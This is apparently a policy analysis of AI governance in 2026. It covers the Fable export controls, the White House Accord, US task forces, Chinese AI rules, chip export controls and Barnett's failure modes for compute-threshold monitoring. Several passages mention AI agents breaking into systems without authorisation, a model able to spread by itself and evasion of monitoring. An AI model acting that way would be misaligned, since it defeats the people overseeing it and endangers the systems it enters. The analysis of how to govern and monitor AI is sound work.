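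It is harder to say whether someone who types a question into Fable and reads the answer has received an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but a Fable user never sees the model's parameters or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the law did not already cover it.

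Commerce could reply that access does transfer technology, because foreign laboratories can train their own models on Fable's answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed, because the same regulations exempt the machine-readable form of a program even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein considers a different argument, that an answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed for a cyberattack. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were too weak to catch those answers, which the two sides disputed.

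Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, with these questions still open.

R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the practical objection that export controls work only where there is something physical to track. That is a good argument about open-weight models but a weaker one about Fable, which Anthropic switched off within hours.

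### The Accord of 29 September

Three months later the administration chose to seek promises from AI companies rather than issue orders, and Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list.

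The Accord has four layers of control, two run by a company's staff, one by outsiders and one by its board. Officials and the companies set dates for these layers on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Layer | What the company should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; meet minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
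| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive the reports and see that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

None of these measures has the force of law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that Congress or regulators might later turn the measures into rules. Until then, a company that misses a deadline breaks a promise to the president but doesn't violate any regulation.

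The companies can also choose how strict their audits are. The Accord names no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two firms could pass audits of very different quality. Financial auditing had a similar weakness until Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the Accord creates no such body. Meeting the Accord's dates would mostly show that the arrangements exist, since four weeks is enough time to hire an auditor but hardly enough to complete a serious audit.

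A public promise can still have some legal force. If a company advertised its models as independently audited but had no auditor, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The FTC would find it hard to build a case on vague wording, such as a statement that companies "aim" to convene a committee.

### The two task forces

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Its job is to coordinate federal policy and consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations. It must also report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120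 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline.

When he announced the Force, Trump did not say whether Clayton can overrule an agency, demand documents from a company or delay a release. Creating a task force gives a president no new authority over private firms, so the Force can compel them only through its members' own agencies. This could matter a lot in Ferguson's case, because he leads the agency investigating the developers and also sits on the Force, which reports to a president who wants developers to police themselves.

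The Justice Department's task force has clearer functions and has prosecutors. A memorandum dated 13 October and published on 5 November directs it to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI across offices. It will also write guidance on when to prosecute and how to judge a company's compliance measures. If prosecutors go easier on companies with working controls, that guidance could do more for the Accord than the signatures did. But the memorandum focuses more on misuse by foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters than on unsafe design by developers. National Law Review warns that offices may have to notify the task force before they open investigations or bring charges, which tends to slow cases down and gives defence lawyers another place to lobby.

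### Can anyone else bind every developer?

The best argument for government is that, unlike the Accord, it can bind companies that do not agree. A law with serious penalties could weaken the race among American developers, because none could win customers by skipping a month of testing that its competitors had to do. Even on the night it lost its models, Anthropic wrote that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

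One objection is that officials depend on the companies for those facts. In June they learnt of the jailbreak from Amazon, and Anthropic built the fix. Commerce has its own specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By Anthropic's account, they tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department shut down a product whose protections its own experts rated highly. Officials will learn more from the staff and computing power that Anthropic has since promised, but Anthropic has a stake in the result. Similarly, the Federal Aviation Administration has long let manufacturers' employees do part of its certification work, which gave it expertise it could not afford but also contributed to its missing the fatal flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX.

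The agencies also have conflicting aims. Anthropic says that in the ten weeks to the end of June it worked closely with the cyber director's office, the Treasury and Commerce on the approach in Trump's order. All three took part in the action against the company. The Pentagon had already cut ties with it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. The government reportedly had no plans to treat other models with similar abilities the same way. So the government used a power that can in theory bind every developer against only one, which was already on bad terms with part of the administration. A law with published criteria would reduce this problem, because a company could show a court that officials had treated its competitor differently.

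Presidents can also easily undo presidential policies. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty and his rule on exports of model parameters, and Trump's successor could drop the Accord without a vote. This is less of a drawback when the facts are uncertain, because mistakes can be corrected quickly. One mistaken letter lasted 18 days at most, whereas mistakes in a statute can last for decades. But a developer that plans data centres years ahead will not reorganise its work around a rule that might disappear in January 2029.

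### The states and the next Congress

State laws already do some of what the Accord asks for. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Companies of this size can easily afford such fines, but the duties apply whether or not a company has signed anything, and they stay in force when the president changes. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, addresses the Accord's weak point, the choice of auditor. It would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers and give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injuries.

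The administration wants fewer state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and told Commerce to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order*. The Justice Department's new task force has taken over the resulting litigation team. An executive order cannot overturn a state law, which takes a court or Congress. Trump's order promised to work with Congress on a uniform federal standard that would override conflicting state rules.

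The November 2026 midterm elections changed control in Congress from January. The new majority picks the committee chairs, who can issue subpoenas. They could ask Lutnick for the evidence behind his June letter, or ask the six companies what their auditors found. Passing a law is much harder, because Trump can veto it and Congress would then need two thirds of both chambers to pass it. Supporters of binding safety rules would probably have to attach them to something he wants, and one of the few candidates is a single national standard that overrides state laws. States could then no longer set stricter rules, so some of the strongest supporters of regulation might well vote against the deal.

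## What can the Chinese government steer, and what would it agree to?

Chinese officials have rules written for AI, while American officials had to adapt an export law to take a model offline. The main Chinese rule is a 2023 regulation on generative AI. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to assess the model's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

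A 2024 technical standard sets numerical requirements for this duty. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from incitement against the state to discrimination and leaks of personal data. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list but no more than 5% on a list of ordinary questions, so it cannot pass by refusing everything.

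The regulation covers only services for the public, so a company can train a model of any size and use it in its own laboratories without registering it. Registration therefore gives the CAC tight control over what Chinese users read but little control over the risks that researchers take before release.

Rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to bring in a human when someone talked of suicide. As the date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents.

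Other powers over AI belong to several ministries and to local governments.

| Body | Main powers over AI |
|---|---|
| CAC | Registers public models, polices content, oversees data security |
| Ministry of Commerce, with the Ministry of Science and Technology | Decide which technologies companies may not export, or may export only with a licence |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Writes economic plans, steers large investments |
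| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Sets industrial standards, regulates telecoms and data centres |
| Ministry of State Security | Investigates espionage and foreign threats |
| Provinces and cities | Offer land, subsidies, investment and cheap computing power |

The State Council, China's cabinet, set the overall direction in August 2025 with its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) started in January 2025. Officials also steer demand for chips, for example by pressing state-funded data centres to buy Chinese ones.

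Chinese officials often give direction informally before they write rules. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the companies' best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Three months later the ministry published draft rules on the subject.

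### Can Beijing direct its laboratories at will?

Many people abroad assume that the Chinese government can steer AI development, and some events support this view. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. The commerce and science ministries acted just as abruptly on 16 October 2026, when they proposed export controls on AI. According to The National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), companies had to register exports of the listed technologies from that day, including transfers already under way. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the export catalogue.

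Officials have had less success getting companies to achieve something. In 2025 they reportedly encouraged DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer, to train its next model on Huawei's chips. The training runs kept failing, and DeepSeek went back to training on Nvidia chips.

Local governments have their own interests too. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Investment helps a local official's career whether or not it fits the national plan, and some provinces had built data centres with few customers. Local commerce offices also handle licences for restricted technology. When ByteDance sought permission in 2020 to sell TikTok's American business, it applied to the commerce bureau of Beijing city, where it is a major employer.

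The ministries also emphasise different things. In his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi called on countries to encourage open source. That same month, the Commerce Ministry was discussing limits on foreign access. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces both positions to an old formula, also present in the generative AI regulation, that gives "equal emphasis" to development and security. This wording lets each ministry stress whichever of the two suits it.

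Disagreement among companies is weaker evidence of the limits of Beijing's power. In spring 2026 Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time, while DeepSeek and Moonshot continued to publish theirs. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* reads Alibaba's decision as company strategy. But it points out that the government already had the power to restrict publication, so officials may simply not have been worried enough to intervene. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips is stronger evidence, because officials had made their wishes known in that case.

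### Why Chinese companies publish their models

Publishing their models lets Chinese developers reach customers they would otherwise struggle to win. A bank in Europe may not want to send its data to a server in China, but it can run a published model on its own machines. Moonshot and its rivals are also short of chips, so they can serve far more people when customers supply the hardware. ChinaTalk adds that openness has earned Chinese companies trust and a global reputation but reduced their revenue. That reputation can come quickly. Within a day of its release in July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

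The government has also gained from this, because foreign companies that build on Chinese models have a reason to oppose being cut off from them.

But nobody can withdraw a published model, so publication limits what every government can do, including China's. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on which the original followed Chinese censorship. It published the new version as R1 1776 in February 2025, and the CAC had no way to stop it.

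A government that wants to control an open-weight model therefore has to act before release, and the October draft, which lists 23 AI technologies, would let Beijing do so. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the ministries would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on the most sensitive national data, and behind agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Other advanced models would need a licence. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) gives three thresholds: $10^{26}$ operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Biden's 2023 reporting rule used the same compute figure.

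Accounts of the draft differ on how its conditions combine. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that a model is restricted if it passes a threshold and its developer also trained it on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. Shivam lists the thresholds separately from the data condition. If The Straits Times is right, a developer that kept such data out of its training could publish a model of any size.

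The draft also has large exceptions. It doesn't cover access through websites and apps or open-source technology that is already public, and it promises quick or automatic licences for open-source exports. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but is not doing so. ChinaTalk thinks the registration requirement is also meant to show officials what companies export before they settle the final list. If so, the ministries began regulating these exports without knowing much about them.

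### Is China racing to the frontier?

How strictly Beijing uses these powers will depend partly on what it wants from AI. Some analysts think it wants to build the most capable systems before the United States does. Others think it mainly wants factories, hospitals and government offices to use good, cheap models.

The best evidence for a race comes from companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is general human-level AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken of going on to superintelligence. In September 2026 Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. But this is evidence of the companies' ambitions, which might be the same even if the government cared only about using AI in factories.

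The case for adoption rests more on government documents. The AI Plus plan sets targets for using AI but none for overtaking American models. Xi praised Chinese AI to business leaders on 18 November by citing models that had helped "hundreds of trades and industries" (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026). Information released before the Shanghai conference put adoption in major Chinese industries above 80%, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026). That figure could mean little if a factory that uses one chatbot counts as an adopter. Public plans are also a poor guide to secret ones, since a government that meant to race might well not announce it.

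Most of what China does fits both views. Because China has few advanced chips, concentrating on uses for cheap models makes sense even if its government badly wants to reach the frontier.

How officials allocate scarce chips would be better evidence. A government in a race would gather them into a few enormous clusters and give one or two laboratories priority, even if hospitals had to wait. A government that put adoption first would spread them among cloud companies and local users. What officials did after a sudden increase in supply would be especially revealing, because shortage could no longer explain a focus on cheap models. Two other signs of a race would be an order to merge the leading laboratories' work and a refusal to license publication of the best models. The October draft gives officials the means to refuse, but its automatic licences suggest that they are not racing, so the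 first few licensing decisions will be better evidence than the draft itself.

What Beijing might sign depends partly on whether it is prioritizing AI adoption or racing. A government that prioritizes adoption would give up fairly little by accepting a limit on the largest training runs, while a government in a race would give up its main aim. Even a government that prioritizes adoption could reject a limit that locked in the American lead.

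### What Beijing says it wants

Xi's Shanghai speech is the fullest official statement. He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and for measures to "forestall loss of control". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. The October draft weakens that complaint, because the Commerce Ministry justified its own controls by citing the risk of attacks on infrastructure, defence industries and government systems.

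Xi wants international AI rules to be based on consensus, with a leading role for the United Nations. China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Serbia and ten African states. The organisation may help poorer countries use AI, and Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. But the United States is not a founding member, and the organisation can do little about the most capable models without the country that builds most of them.

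Beijing has publicly rejected American calls to slow down. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to pace itself. Two days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance (The Korea Times, *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, 2026). But Amodei had also asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on remote access to data centres, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Guo's reply does not settle whether China would refuse a slowdown without those restrictions.

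His tone changed within a day, and on 15 September he called for countries to "promptly strengthen safeguards" against AI getting out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Chinese authorities had just released the third version of their AI safety framework, which classifies risks and recommends safeguards.

China's security officials worry about somewhat different dangers than Amodei does. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an essay on 13 September naming six main risks, including threats to the political regime. Chen put social stability first and cyber threats second, and did not mention human extinction, according to Thorbecke's *AI armageddon looks different from China*. An American proposal based on extinction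 might not persuade him, but one about AI agents breaking into hospitals or power grids would address something he already fears.

### Liu Chong's proposal

Later that month Liu Chong suggested in more detail what the two governments could discuss. He directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with ties to Chen's ministry. Choi's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* summarises Liu's article from a report in the South China Morning Post.

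Liu wants the two countries to start with a shared vocabulary of risk. They would agree on how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should make a developer slow or stop training. Neither side would have to share model parameters or change its industrial policy. Liu wants this cooperation to continue if the technological rivalry gets worse.

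He argues against fixed red lines because AI changes too fast for anyone to say exactly where safety ends, and he prefers responses that grow with the risk. For example, if a red line banned any unauthorised access, an AI agent that got into a foreign company's test server without doing harm would commit the same violation as one that stole hospital records. With graded responses, the first might lead to a short notice and the second to an urgent call and a halt in training.

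Nuclear safety has had a graded scale since 1990, the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7 and helps governments and the public quickly understand how bad an accident is. It also shows a weakness in Liu's idea, because the country where an accident happens usually rates it. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident 4, then 5, and raised it to 7 only after a month. A government in a technological race would have an even stronger reason to choose a low number. With a simple line, it would be harder to argue about whether someone had crossed it.

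Researchers at Liu's institute hold different views on this. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li Yan, who heads the institute's research on technology and cybersecurity, calls for limits on military uses of AI and says international rules could cap competition or draw red lines. She also suggests China and the United States notify each other of major incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together.

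Neither author speaks for the government, but Liu's institute is close enough to it that officials probably did not object to the article. The point about stopping training is the most interesting because it allows in principle for the kind of slowdown that the Foreign Ministry had seemed to dismiss two weeks earlier. But evidence of danger would trigger this slowdown, and both countries would have agreed beforehand on what counts as evidence.

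Incident notification is the easiest of these ideas for Beijing to accept, since it has already agreed to a channel for this. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, said in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026) that he understood the channel was already operating. Washington will find it harder to accept Liu's request that American companies take the lead in disclosing risks. His reason is that most leading American models are closed. But a published model does not show what happened in the laboratory that trained it, so American negotiators would have good reason to ask the same of Moonshot and DeepSeek.

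## How much control do advanced chips give, and how long will it last?

Chinese officials could urge DeepSeek to train on Huawei's chips, but they couldn't make the training runs succeed. The company needed Nvidia's chips, and the American government has some control over who gets those. Control over chips is an unusual way to influence AI development because it can constrain developers who haven't agreed to any limits and who answer to another government. This control weakens as China makes better chips and as developers everywhere learn to do more with fewer chips.

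### Why chips are easier to control than models

The parameters of a leading open-weight model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms, and somebody has to build, ship and power thousands of these servers. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a developer who wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying them. A government that missed one shipment can therefore still stop the next.

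Very few companies can make the parts of an AI chip.

| Stage | Main companies | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep the processor running. A country that lacks either EUV machines or high-bandwidth memory can still make AI chips, but they will be slower or much more expensive.

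A competing supply chain would take a long time to build. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett also considers it much easier to track new chips as they leave the factory than to find those already sold.

### What the supplier countries can do

A chip has to pass through every stage of production, so one government can hold up production by refusing to supply one stage. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, and no other company sells them. South Korea has less power over memory because Micron could replace some of its supply.

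The United States uses one rule to control many goods made abroad with American technology. In December 2024 the Commerce Department widened that rule and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Washington can therefore restrict what a Korean memory maker ships to Shanghai. Allies have sometimes acted first, though. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes American curbs on chipmaking equipment in October 2023 as an apparent attempt to match recent Japanese and Dutch ones.

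In theory these countries could also set terms for American developers. The Netherlands and Taiwan could agree to supply chips only for data centres that accept safety inspections, and OpenAI would have no other supplier. But Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, and all three countries have business to lose in China. ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales in China, where Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories. So the allies mostly use this power to help or resist American policy, and have not used it to pursue an AI policy of their own.

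### From the H20 to the H200

The United States imposed its first broad restrictions on AI chip sales to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, including the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. It dropped its opposition in July, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chips.

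In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's processing power, in exchange for a 25% tariff. Over the next six months the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The figure, from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, covers approvals, which may exceed deliveries. The customers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which are all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military links.

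Nvidia had lobbied hard for these sales. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, summarise its argument that if China can buy less powerful American chips, it will stay dependent on them and have less reason to develop its own. According to the committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter, Commerce shared its proposed conditions of sale with Nvidia early in 2026. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested edits, and Teter relayed the Chinese companies' position to US agencies. Regulators often consult the industries they regulate, but here they were hearing from the customers whose use of the chips they meant to limit. It isn't clear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits.

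### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies could also get American chips by renting them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips once China could no longer buy the best ones. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* (January 2025), Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

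On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, released a rule against this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it has "knowledge" that the centre will give a Chinese-headquartered company a "significant volume" of computing power. The same applies to companies from about twenty other places, including Russia and Iran. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users. Separately, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the buyer is an American company that files reports.

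The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the limit allows

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989\times 16}\approx 758\ \text{chips}$$

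At 40% of their top speed, which is typical in training, 758 chips would need more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold for reporting a training run under Biden's former rule. The limit is therefore low enough to stop a company from training a frontier model in one rented data centre. It also applies to the combined total of centres that share work, so a company cannot avoid it by renting 700 chips in each of fifty places.

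The rule requires a licence but bans nothing outright. Commerce will decide applications case by case, so how strict the rule is will depend on who gets licences. Commerce had approved 900,000 chips for China itself, about 1,200 times the limit (somewhat less in processing power, if many were weaker AMD models). Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so the main effects may not appear until after 17 February 2027.

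Commerce also says that renting such chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, because an earlier rule barred exports "for an entity" based in China. Most companies had thought this covered only delivery of the chips themselves. A data centre that relied on that interpretation may have been breaking the law for three years.

### Who decides, Treasury or Commerce?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, though departments rarely announce that someone else wrote their rules.

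Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spent months trying to get the Commerce Department to act against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American investigators suspected it of smuggling some of the chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Bessent wanted the company on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign companies that need a licence to get American technology. Curi and Caputo (2026) found in *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* that Commerce had not added any company to the list in more than a year. Their sources said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared escalating the trade war.

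Six unnamed sources told Caputo and Curi that Trump approved action against chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November. After the third approval, Lutnick reportedly offered to "develop some options and come back". Commerce denies that Bessent confronted Lutnick, but Bessent blamed the department on television on 13 November for not restricting Nvidia chips to China. He said that State, Defense and the trade representative had agreed with him for months and that Commerce "has the pen" (The Korea Times, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

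If the sources are right, a department held up Trump's decision for half a year by not acting on it. Trump may instead have kept changing his mind. One official said Lutnick had met him privately to talk him out of the limits. Either way, Xi can't easily tell which American policy he is negotiating over.

A scandal helped Bessent's side. On 12 November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of working for China, which China denies. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, but by then the scandal had drawn attention to Commerce's inaction and the new rule was in force. Congress also took more interest. IBTimes UK's *Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick, But He'll Testify on NVIDIA* reports that Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, threatened to subpoena Lutnick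 after he withdrew from a hearing, and that the White House said on 1 December that Lutnick would testify.

### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by months rather than years. The clearest sign is that IFP estimates the top American laboratories have sixteen times as much compute as the top Chinese ones. Some of that gap would exist without the controls, because American investors also put far more money into AI. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's trouble with Huawei's chips and Zhipu's reported delays fit this account.

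The effect is harder to see in the models. Chinese models stayed about seven months behind on average through 2025, although the controls had been in place since 2022. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on only 2,048 chips. These were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence that the first controls were too loose than that controls don't work, as people often claim. Distillation narrows the gap in models further.

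Supporters of selling more chips to China argue that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department tried to limit this by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export law (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025), but few buyers inside China were likely to obey.

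Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, and in 2025 officials steered companies away from the H20 even though Washington was willing to allow its sale. If Beijing wants a domestic industry this much, it can reserve customers for Huawei whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell. Selling more H200s would then give Chinese laboratories compute now and delay Huawei very little. The argument that controls push China to develop substitutes is also weaker for chipmaking machines and memory, because without them Huawei can't easily turn extra demand into better chips.

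The controls have also led the two governments to retaliate against each other. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States a day after the American rule of December 2024. On 29 September 2025 Commerce extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*), and China followed with rare-earth controls ten days later. The deal at Busan suspended both, so a control can be useful in bargaining. But if Trump gives up a chip control in return for rare earths, he can no longer use it as a safeguard against dangerous AI.

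### Four ways to lose the option

A government that does not want to restrain AI today might still want the option in 2030. Barnett examines what could take that option away. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which favours an international halt to developing more powerful AI, so he starts from a high estimate of the danger. But he argues that a government would need largely the same monitoring to slow or redirect AI as to stop it.

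He assumes a system, based on a draft international agreement, that bans training runs above a compute threshold and gathers large clusters of chips in monitored data centres. He then describes, in four groups, fifteen ways this system could fail and judges how hard each failure would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Losing track of existing chips or of new production | Evasion of chip monitoring |
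| Training thresholds | Algorithmic progress; new methods, including running models for longer | Training spread over many small clusters; failure of limits on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can spread by itself | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes such as a US-China war | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

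The almost irreversible failures all involve information, either a method people have learnt or a file they can copy. This is why Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Developers make many copies of a model during ordinary training, and nobody knows how a developer could prove to a rival that it has deleted them all. A RAND report that Barnett cites considers shutting down the global internet to stop a model that spreads by itself, but even that might fail.

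### How quickly a compute threshold wears out

Algorithmic progress means that developers find ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year. If it falls by a factor of $r$ each year, a hundredfold fall takes

$$t=\frac{\ln 100}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

Suppose a government bans training runs of $10^{26}$ operations because models trained at that scale are dangerous. To finish such a run in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,500 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, and a data centre that large is hard to hide. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model later falls a hundredfold, the developer needs only 325 chips.

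| Yearly fall in compute needed | Hundredfold fall | From 32,500 chips to 750 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 0.9 years |

The last column shows how long the same model would take to fit under a limit like the one in the November rule. Better chips would shorten all these times. The government could keep lowering its threshold, but at a few hundred chips it would also have to inspect universities and ordinary companies.

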